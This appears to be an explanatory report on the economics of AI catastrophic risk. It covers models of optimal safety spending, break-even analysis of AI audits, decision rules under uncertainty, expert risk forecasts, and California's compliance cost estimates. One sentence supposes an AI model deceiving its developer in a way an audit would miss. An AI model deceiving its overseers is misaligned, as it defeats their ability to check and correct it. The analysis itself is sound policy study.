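The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The calculation of how far the risk falls uses ten years of spending, but the cost includes only one year of lost consumption. If the cost also covers ten years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the baseline gives 0.3 instead of 3. The best amount is then zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. Most of the random runs would also give zero.

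Even with this correction, a higher risk can justify large budgets. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk of 5% and the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

They can also hold if safety spending works better than Jones assumes. His baseline is pessimistic, since a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, buys a reduction in risk of only a quarter of a percentage point. In his talks, Jones has argued for spending less, about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP. He describes this sum as easy to justify in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Break-even analysis can check that claim. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years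 costs $1 trillion, so it pays for itself if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,300. Under the baseline assumptions, it would cut the risk by only about 0.01 points. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it works about three times as well as Jones's model assumes, which is quite possible for the first dollars in a neglected field.

### The case without future generations

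Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's with a simpler argument. They respond to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley point out that many voters reject this premise. A government that accepted it would also have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that reduced the risk only slightly, and no democracy would keep such a government in office.

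They therefore count only the deaths that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count, and they cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the risk of one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

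Next they price a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The package costs less than $400 billion over the decade, and they judge that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
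- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package passes even though Shulman and Thornley count all the costs at the start and the benefits only at the end. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

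AI is a small part of this package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, out of itemized costs of about $320 billion. The package as a whole could therefore succeed even if the AI spending achieved nothing. Taken separately, and on their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

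Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to ask governments for this kind of policy. They argue that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for extra projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

### What the world spends now

Actual spending on AI safety is far below any of these sums. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $0.5 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and a few count the same money twice. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

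One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion, roughly 170 times the 2026 total. Jones says in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Governments contribute less than philanthropists do. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of grants and events up to June 2026, lists $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and $20 million from the US National Science Foundation. Those sums cover several years.

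Developers' own spending is the largest unknown. For the Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Even at $1 million each, they would cost less than $400 million a year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own.

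Computing may cost the developers more than staff. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how it allocates computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But counting these costs would not close the gap. If developers spent ten times as much as philanthropists, the combined total would be about $20 billion, still less than 0.1% of American GDP.

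### How much rests on guesswork

Critics can fairly say that the risk estimates are guesses. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there are no past cases to base estimates on. Surveys of experts don't solve the problem. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in one earlier survey, AI researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because the case often holds as long as the risk exceeds some low value. Their benefit calculation uses only the reduction in risk, not its level. But the level still limits how far the risk can fall, since a risk of 0.05% can't fall by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is that unlikely can reject the conclusion without making an economic error.

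Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics, because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the cost of the pandemic measures they propose. A similar argument for AI would have to start from smaller harms that have already happened, such as cyberattacks, and show that precautions against catastrophe also reduce those harms.

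The effect of safety spending is even harder to estimate than the risk. Platypus Economics compares AI safety with airbags, which cost American drivers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. Researchers can calculate that figure because they can compare many crashes with and without airbags, but nobody can compare worlds with and without AI safety research. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP on safety could eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk, a range that covers almost every possibility. Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment to support their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit the current evidence.

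Their package is about 30 times as effective per dollar as safety spending in Jones's baseline. The two estimates cover different dangers, so both could be right, but the difference is large enough to determine whether a big budget is worthwhile.

Even useful safety work may not expand quickly. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models a possible surge of donations from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies. In the main scenario, the money available for AI safety in 2028 is 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can responsibly use only about four times the 2025 level. The scenario depends on uncertain company valuations and guesses about donors, but it gives a reason to doubt that $100 billion next year would buy 50 times as much safety as $2 billion. Training researchers now, so that the field can use more money later, may be a better first step.

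### Can the value of a statistical life cover extinction?

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, for example by looking at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Scaling that value up in proportion to the risk eventually produces nonsense. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million to each person, which is more than most people will ever have.

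These precautions involve much smaller changes. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers an American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 20,000 each year, which is within the usual range. The objection applies more strongly to the baseline in Jones's paper, where people give up a large part of their income, though his model allows for this by making each remaining dollar more valuable.

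The usual value placed on a life may also be too low for extinction, in which everyone would die together. That value is based on what individuals would pay for their own safety, which leaves out the end of families, languages and everything people hoped to leave behind. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British government guidance has recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, and they argue that deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic deserve similar treatment. The correction could be large, but economists can't estimate it from market data.

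The result also depends on the value given to a year of healthy life. Some health economists use $50,000, a figure that dates from the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley update it to $100,000, which makes their 0.1-point reduction in risk worth about $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion ceiling on the package's cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test on its most cautious assumptions, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

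### A budget is not a rule

A government that accepted all of this would conclude that it should give up more for safety, but it would still have to decide whether to require audits, fund research or slow development. Jones leaves that open, though he suggests taxing the chips that developers use to train AI to fund safety research. In Gilson's article, he also mentions international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, but doubts they would work as well if billions of people had access to the technology.

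Jones's model is a poor guide to rules that delay AI. It takes income as given, so safety spending in the model never postpones a medical treatment or slows growth. To apply the model to a delay that cost users $100 billion, one would have to count that loss as $100 billion of spending, just as the Covid comparison counted lost economic activity. An earlier paper by Jones does weigh the growth AI could bring against the risk of extinction.

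Because the lives at stake are worth so much, a rule's effect on risk matters more than the cost of complying with it. At $10 million for each American life, a rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by one chance in 3.3 million. Almost any rule that reduces the risk would be worth its cost. But a rule that raised the risk by the same amount would do $1 billion of harm on top of its cost, and in some models of the AI race, well-meant rules can do this. In the simplified two-firm model, for instance, limiting computing power made the race more dangerous. A regulator who takes extinction seriously should worry less about whether an audit costs $1 million or $5 million than about whether it makes developers more careful or merely moves their staff from safety research to paperwork.

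## How can a rule be judged when the probabilities are disputed?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a number on the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A casino faces risk, because it knows how often a roulette wheel lands on zero. People disagree about whether the odds of harm from AI can be estimated at all. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

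Governments have to decide about audits and tests anyway. Break-even analysis can help them, because it doesn't require anyone to know the odds.

### Working backwards from the cost

The inputs in the following example are assumptions, not measurements:

- Ten developers each spend $20 million a year on audits, or $200 million in all.
- The feared catastrophe would kill one million people. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $10 trillion.

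Dividing $200 million by $10 trillion gives 0.00002, so the audits pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 50,000, for example from 0.1% to 0.098%.

Now suppose developers have to wait for the auditor before they release a model. If each of the ten developers releases one model a year, each release waits 25 days, and users lose $20 million for every day of waiting, the delay costs $5 billion a year. The rule then costs $5.2 billion and has to cut the probability by about 1 in 1,900, which is 26 times the cut needed without the delay. Because most of the cost now comes from the delay, doubling the auditors' fees would raise the total only to $5.4 billion, while halving the wait would lower it to $2.7 billion.

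The audits reduce risk only if somebody acts differently because of them. Suppose each audit has a 1-in-20 chance of finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, developers fix half of the flaws found, and an unfixed flaw has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing the catastrophe that year. Ten audits a year would then lead to an average of one repair every four years. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, which is worth $500 million.

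| What happens after the audits | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fix half the flaws, and no release waits | $500 million | $200 million | +$300 million |
| Developers fix a tenth of the flaws, and no release waits | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
| Developers change nothing, and no release waits | $0 | $200 million | −$200 million |
| Developers fix half the flaws, and every release waits | $500 million | $5.2 billion | −$4.7 billion |
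| Developers fix half the flaws, and only the flawed models wait | $500 million | $450 million | +$50 million |

A regulator sometimes has to accept a delay to get the safety benefit. A yearly audit like the one in the Illinois law need not delay any release, but the public may have been using a model for months by the time the auditor finds a flaw. The last row of the table leaves out most of the delay because it assumes that auditors work alongside the developer's own testers and that only a bad result delays the release.

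Break-even analysis gives the threshold a rule must meet but doesn't show whether the rule meets it. The figure of 1 in 50,000 depends only on the cost of the rule and the size of the harm, so a rule that cost developers the same $200 million a year but did nothing for safety would have the same threshold. To find out whether audits reduce risk enough, officials need evidence about what auditors find and what developers do in response. Even a rule that meets the threshold may be a poor choice if another rule would remove more risk for the same money.

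Sometimes the threshold alone is enough to judge a rule. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile at every point in that range, so a more precise estimate isn't needed. But if the benefits and the costs could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method can't show whether the rule is worthwhile. The invented audit rule has the same problem, because a reasonable person could put its effect above or below 1 in 50,000.

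### When the worst cases dominate

The example also assumed a catastrophe of a single size. An AI accident might kill a thousand people or a billion, and the rarest accidents may account for most of the expected harm, as with these made-up probabilities:

| Deaths | Loss at $10 million a life | Yearly probability | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
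| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 billion | $10,000 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $10 billion |

From each row to the next, the accident becomes 1,000 times bigger but only 100 times rarer. An analyst who dismissed one-in-a-million accidents as too unlikely would miss nine tenths of the expected harm.

A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that economists had neglected the fat tail of climate change. He estimated very roughly that, if governments tightened policy only gradually, the world would have a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

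Weitzman thought fat tails were a general problem with unfamiliar dangers. People who estimate a distribution from limited data also have to estimate its spread, and they may guess too low. Once they allow for that error, they assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes. More data helps, but there are few past extreme events to learn from.

His "dismal theorem" is that, under some conditions, the tail is so fat that the expected loss has no limit. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains it with a simpler model, which works roughly as follows. Let c be what people can consume after a disaster, as a fraction of what they consume today. The value to them of one more dollar is proportional to

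c^(−α)

where α measures how averse people are to risk. For small values of c, the probability that consumption falls below c is roughly proportional to

c^a

where a low value of a means a fat tail. Each time c becomes ten times smaller, the value of a dollar rises by a factor of 10^α and the probability falls by a factor of 10^a.

Jones's model of safety spending sets α at 2, which makes a dollar 100 times more valuable at each step. If each step is also 1,000 times less probable, each worse disaster adds less to the total, which stays finite. If each step is only ten times less probable, each worse disaster adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. An economist who took the infinite total literally would tell people to give up almost everything now to have slightly more after a disaster.

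Weitzman did not take this result literally. He capped the loss using a figure for the end of civilization, analogous to the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on that figure, which nobody knows.

Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. People in Weitzman's model would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000, and no real society behaves like that. The infinite expected loss disappears if the harm has an upper limit. Nordhaus used evidence from ancient ice to set an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

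He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Across all the disasters, he estimated a at about 4.2 and concluded that the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. The evidence is weakest for falls in output of more than 70%, where his estimate drops to about 2.4 with a wide margin of error, and all the data at the far end of the tail come from Liberia.

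Nordhaus's best point for regulators is that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If the largest asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, their probability would not affect which defense to build. Nordhaus still thought that rare disasters deserved careful attention, including "robotic enslavement". Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its details.

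Both economists' points apply to AI. An AI disaster can't kill more people than there are, so the expected harm is finite as long as each life has a finite value. But most of the expected harm can still come from the worst cases, as in the table of made-up probabilities. An audit's benefits include avoiding those cases only to the extent that the audit makes them less likely. If an auditor would catch careless data handling but not a model deceiving its developer, the audit's estimated benefits shouldn't include preventing the disaster in the billion-death row.

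### Avoiding the worst outcome

Someone who trusts none of the probabilities may prefer a decision rule that doesn't use them, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks like the sensible choice.

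B is attractive because it gives up little. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when people could not estimate the odds, found the worst outcome unacceptable and cared little about gains beyond what the safe option guaranteed. Gardiner used these conditions to argue for precaution on climate change and genetically modified crops.

Sunstein doubts that people often care so little about the gains. He writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, which is absurd for a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a bad idea for regulation in general, though attractive in some circumstances.

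He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing safety does not cost a great deal. If nobody can estimate the odds of a genuine catastrophe, and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he considers strong protection reasonable: "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it."

Precautions can have catastrophic worst cases too. Sunstein objected in *Paralyzing Principle* (Cato Institute, 2002) that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A long pause in AI development might leave the world without a vaccine that AI would have found in time for the next pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. If mass death is the worst case both with a pause and without one, maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives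 no basis for choosing between them.

Maximin is even less useful for judging audits. A ban might remove a worst case, but an audit only makes it less likely, and maximin doesn't depend on likelihood. Under strict maximin, cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1% would have no value, because extinction would still be possible.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that officials can't avoid judging probabilities. A pedestrian at a crossing has to walk or wait, and either choice reflects a judgment about the traffic. By the same reasoning, a government that rejects the $200 million audit rule on cost grounds is acting as if the audits would cut the yearly risk by less than 1 in 50,000. Sunstein answers this kind of argument by saying that making a decision doesn't show knowledge of the odds, since his two Labradors also make decisions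 about cars and strangers.

Phillips-Robins wants American agencies to put numbers on catastrophic risks but also to explain their reasoning in words, because it is easy to make mistakes when multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. That seems the better approach for AI rules, since people can at least challenge a guess that an official has written down.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

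The most recent detailed figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). AI experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows their median estimates, which depend on how fast AI advances by 2030.

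| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Respondents thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, said 70%, and the general public said 35%.

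These medians hide enormous disagreement about the largest disasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split in the Nordic countries when it polled 50 researchers and experts, as reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%, while other respondents thought it was low or said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

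A few very high answers can pull a survey's mean far above its median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An official who used the mean in a cost-benefit analysis would estimate about three times the benefit of one who used the median.

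Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together experts worried about AI and a group of skeptics, mainly superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much toward the other. They also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

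Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. Her example is a statement by Anthropic's head of alignment science that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, IBTimes Australia, 2026).

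Even so, very different estimates can support the same decision. The next table shows what share of the risk the audit rule would have to remove to break even under each group's estimate. It counts only American deaths, at $10 million each, and assumes that the same share of people would die in America as worldwide. It treats an existential catastrophe as the death of everyone and spreads each risk evenly over the forecast's years.

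| Whose estimate | Share of the risk to remove, audits only ($200 million a year) | With delay ($5.2 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Worried experts, 20% by 2100 | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| Median expert, slow progress, 0.08% by 2030 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Median expert, rapid progress, 1% by 2030 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

If the audits cause no delay, even the skeptics should accept them as long as they remove at least 0.4% of the risk. If delay costs $5 billion, the skeptics should accept the audits only if they believe that audits prevent at least 10% of AI catastrophes, which would be a large effect for an audit. The worried experts would accept the rule in either case, unless they thought it did almost nothing or made matters worse. The disagreement about the odds therefore matters most for rules that delay releases.

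Officials should be careful about using these forecasts as the baseline, meaning the risk without the rule. Some forecasters presumably gave low answers because they expect governments to step in, as a reader argues in a comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters expect little harm because they expect rules, it would be circular to use their forecasts to argue that rules are unnecessary.

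It would be more useful to ask experts how much precautions would change the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" precautions, the estimate fell to about 12%. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21% to 12%.

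A drop of nearly ten percentage points in five years, or about two a year, is far more than the audit rule needs, but the study defines catastrophe very broadly, to include events that cause more than a million deaths and events that cause more than $100 billion in financial losses. Cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by two percentage points is worth $2 billion, so the $5.2 billion version of the audit rule would not be worth its cost even if it achieved the whole reduction. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, the same reduction is worth $200 billion, and the rule would be worth its cost if it achieved 3% of it.

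Saeri and colleagues described the precautions briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement, if any, the experts would credit to audits.

Narrower questions avoid some of these problems. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how particular AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. Safeguards costing $200 million a year would therefore break even if they cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.02 percentage points, and officials could compare the experts' estimates directly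 with that figure.

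## How do governments estimate the cost of complying with AI rules?

Break-even analysis starts from what a rule costs, and the audit example simply assumed a figure of $20 million per developer. Governments that propose real rules have to estimate one. Most of them use a short formula:

Compliance cost = hours of work per firm × hourly wage × number of firms

If a rule gives 1,000 firms 50 hours of extra work each, at $60 an hour, the total cost is $3 million. Officials usually have to estimate the number of firms, the hours and the hourly rate before any firm has done the work.

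One of the most detailed American cost estimates comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law. In 2024 it proposed that businesses handling a lot of personal data should audit their cybersecurity every year, assess the risks of what they do with the data, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. The rules apply to retailers and consultancies as well as technology companies, and they aren't aimed at catastrophic risk. But frontier AI laws also require audits and risk assessments, and officials would estimate the cost of those in much the same way.

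### 120 hours at $56.40

The agency hired economists to estimate the cost. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) put the direct cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion in the first year. They assumed that the audits, risk assessments and automated-decision rules would each cost 15–30% as much in later years as in the first, once firms had set up their systems.

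| Part of the proposal | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Rules on automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

For the risk assessments, for example, the economists estimated 120 hours per firm after talking to people in the industry. They averaged the hourly pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get a wage of about $56.40. At that rate, the assessments cost each firm $6,768.

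They had no way to know how firms would divide the work. If lawyers did half of it and the other two groups a quarter each, the average wage would be about $67 and the cost about $8,100. Employers also pay for health insurance, payroll taxes and office space, so an hour of work costs them more than the wage. Some firms will hire outsiders instead. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute found that the going rate for cybersecurity consultants was $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760 per firm.

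The number of firms that would need an assessment was even less certain. California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but nobody knew how many used data in ways risky enough to require one. Behnke and colleagues calculated the total cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of the businesses did, and got $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. The $207 million in the table is the average of these totals, which in effect assumes that 58% of the businesses would need an assessment.

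Analysts estimating the cost of the rules on automated decisions assumed that a software developer earning $91.14 an hour would spend four to six hours a day on the changes for 60 working days, or $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. They based these hours on their own reading of the rules and on what experts had told them about the other parts.

Audits make up more than half of the first-year total. A company with over $1 billion in revenue would pay $362,500 for its first audit, or 30% less if it already followed a recognized security framework. Only about 563 companies are that large, and they account for roughly $173 million of the $2.0 billion. Most of the cost falls on the thousands of businesses with less than $100 million in revenue.

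### Which costs count as new

Behnke and colleagues' figure of 120 hours covers only the extra work of organizing and recording information that, in their view, existing law already required businesses to have. They treated the rest of the risk assessment as part of the baseline, so the figure looks low compared with the months that several employees usually spend on a full assessment.

The economists treated lost revenue the same way. The proposal would have banned uses of personal data whose risks to privacy outweigh their benefits, and a business that had to stop selling data might lose a lot of money. This loss was counted as zero because such uses already break laws against unfair business practices, and the economists assumed that every business obeys those laws.

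This is a standard way to set a baseline, but a business may see the cost differently. Suppose a retailer assesses its risks properly for the first time, and only because it now has to file a report. The retailer pays for months of work, but the official estimate includes only three weeks of it. A critic and an official could therefore agree on the hours worked but disagree about how much the rule costs.

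The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay, because the formula has no term for it. This may matter little for rules about personal data, but delay could be most of the cost of a rule that held back new AI models. In the audit example, waiting cost 25 times as much as the audits.

### Benefits from cybercrime alone

Behnke and colleagues put a dollar figure on only one benefit, reduced cybercrime. They described many others, such as less discrimination by automated systems and more control over personal data, but found no data to measure them. The automated-decision rules therefore had a first-year cost of $835 million and no measured benefit.

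The economists based the cybercrime estimate on the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of crime, including ransomware and identity theft. They projected these losses to 2036 and multiplied them by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware gang's victims reported the attack. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses.

| | 2027 | 2036 |
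|---|---|---|
| Reported losses without the rules | $2.4 billion | $105.2 billion |
| All losses, if victims report 20% of them | $12 billion | $526 billion |
| Losses prevented, at 12.6% | $1.5 billion | $66.3 billion |

A loss of $526 billion would be about an eighth of California's current annual output. An error in the growth rate seems to account for much of the projected increase, though cybercrime may well grow quickly. The economists took the total growth in losses between 2016 and 2023 and divided it by the number of years. If losses quadruple in seven years, they have grown by 300%, and dividing by seven gives 43% a year. But losses that grew by 43% every year would be 12 times as large after seven years. The correct rate is about 22%. The projected benefits rise by roughly half each year, which is consistent with compounding a rate calculated this way.

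The figure of 12.6% is also weak. It comes from an IBM survey in which organizations that were badly out of line with security regulations lost an average of $5.05 million per data breach, 12.6% more than the average for all organizations. Those organizations may differ from others in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of an audit. The figure also fits poorly with the cost estimate. The economists kept the cost of risk assessments low by assuming that businesses already obey existing law, but they based the benefit on a comparison with organizations that don't.

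The rules might still be worthwhile. If losses stayed at the 2027 level of $12 billion a year, preventing 12.6% of them would save about $15 billion over ten years. The rules would cost $9.7 billion over the same period, so they would break even if they prevented about 8% of the losses. Judging whether audits can do that requires evidence from audits, not data on the growth of cybercrime.

### How $3.5 billion became a $27 billion loss

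California requires agencies to estimate a major rule's effect on the whole state economy as well as its direct cost. Behnke and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, a simulation in which a cost in one industry spreads to others through prices, wages and investment. In the first year, the direct cost of $3.5 billion reduced investment by $31 billion, the state's economic output by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs. Investment fell by about nine times the direct cost because companies in the model respond strongly to lower profits.

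The simulated economy then recovers. As the savings from reduced cybercrime grow, businesses and households have more to spend and invest, and by 2036 the state's output is about $280 billion higher than it would have been without the rules. The recovery therefore depends on the same forecast in which cybercrime losses reach $526 billion.

In a letter about the assessment, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method but questioned the results. It asked why investment should first fall by 5.5% and then end up nearly 36% above the baseline, even in industries that the rules don't directly affect. It also pointed out that the assessment treated $6 billion of extra tax revenue as a 0.3% increase, which would be right only if California collected about $2 trillion a year in taxes. The actual increase would be 2–3%.

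Opponents of the rules can cite the simulation's 98,000 lost jobs, while supporters can cite its 241,000 extra jobs in 2036. The direct cost is a better guide than either figure because it at least rests on hours and wages that a reader can check.

### How the estimate fell by half

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told the agency that both the draft rules and the economic assessment needed significant revisions, and later called the economic analysis "paper-thin". In May 2025 the agency published a narrower version of the rules. Its staff estimated the first-year cost at about $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026.

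The estimated ten-year cost of complying with the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* splits the new estimate into 71% for cybersecurity audits, 13% for risk assessments, 9% for automated decisions and 7% for updates to older rules.

Much of the reduction came from changes to the rules themselves. The automated-decision rules now apply only when a system replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in an important decision, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job. The agency estimates that 10% of businesses, or 5,233, make decisions this way. At the original cost per firm, that would cut the first-year cost of these rules from $835 million to about $143 million. The agency also dropped some of the audit paperwork, which it thought would cut the hours by 25%.

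But part of the reduction came from a different baseline. Behnke and colleagues assumed that only 10% of businesses with less than $100 million in revenue followed a security framework, and applied the 30% discount on audit costs only to those that did. The agency applied the discount to every business, reasoning that all of them should already be following a framework because existing law requires reasonable security. This change alone cut the estimated cost of an audit for the smaller businesses by more than a quarter, without reducing the work any business would have to do.

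The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the agency had weakened the rules and delayed the audits. The increase seems to come from moving the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. The assumed losses from cybercrime grow so fast that adding 2037 raises the benefits by $111 billion, while dropping 2027 removes only $1.5 billion.

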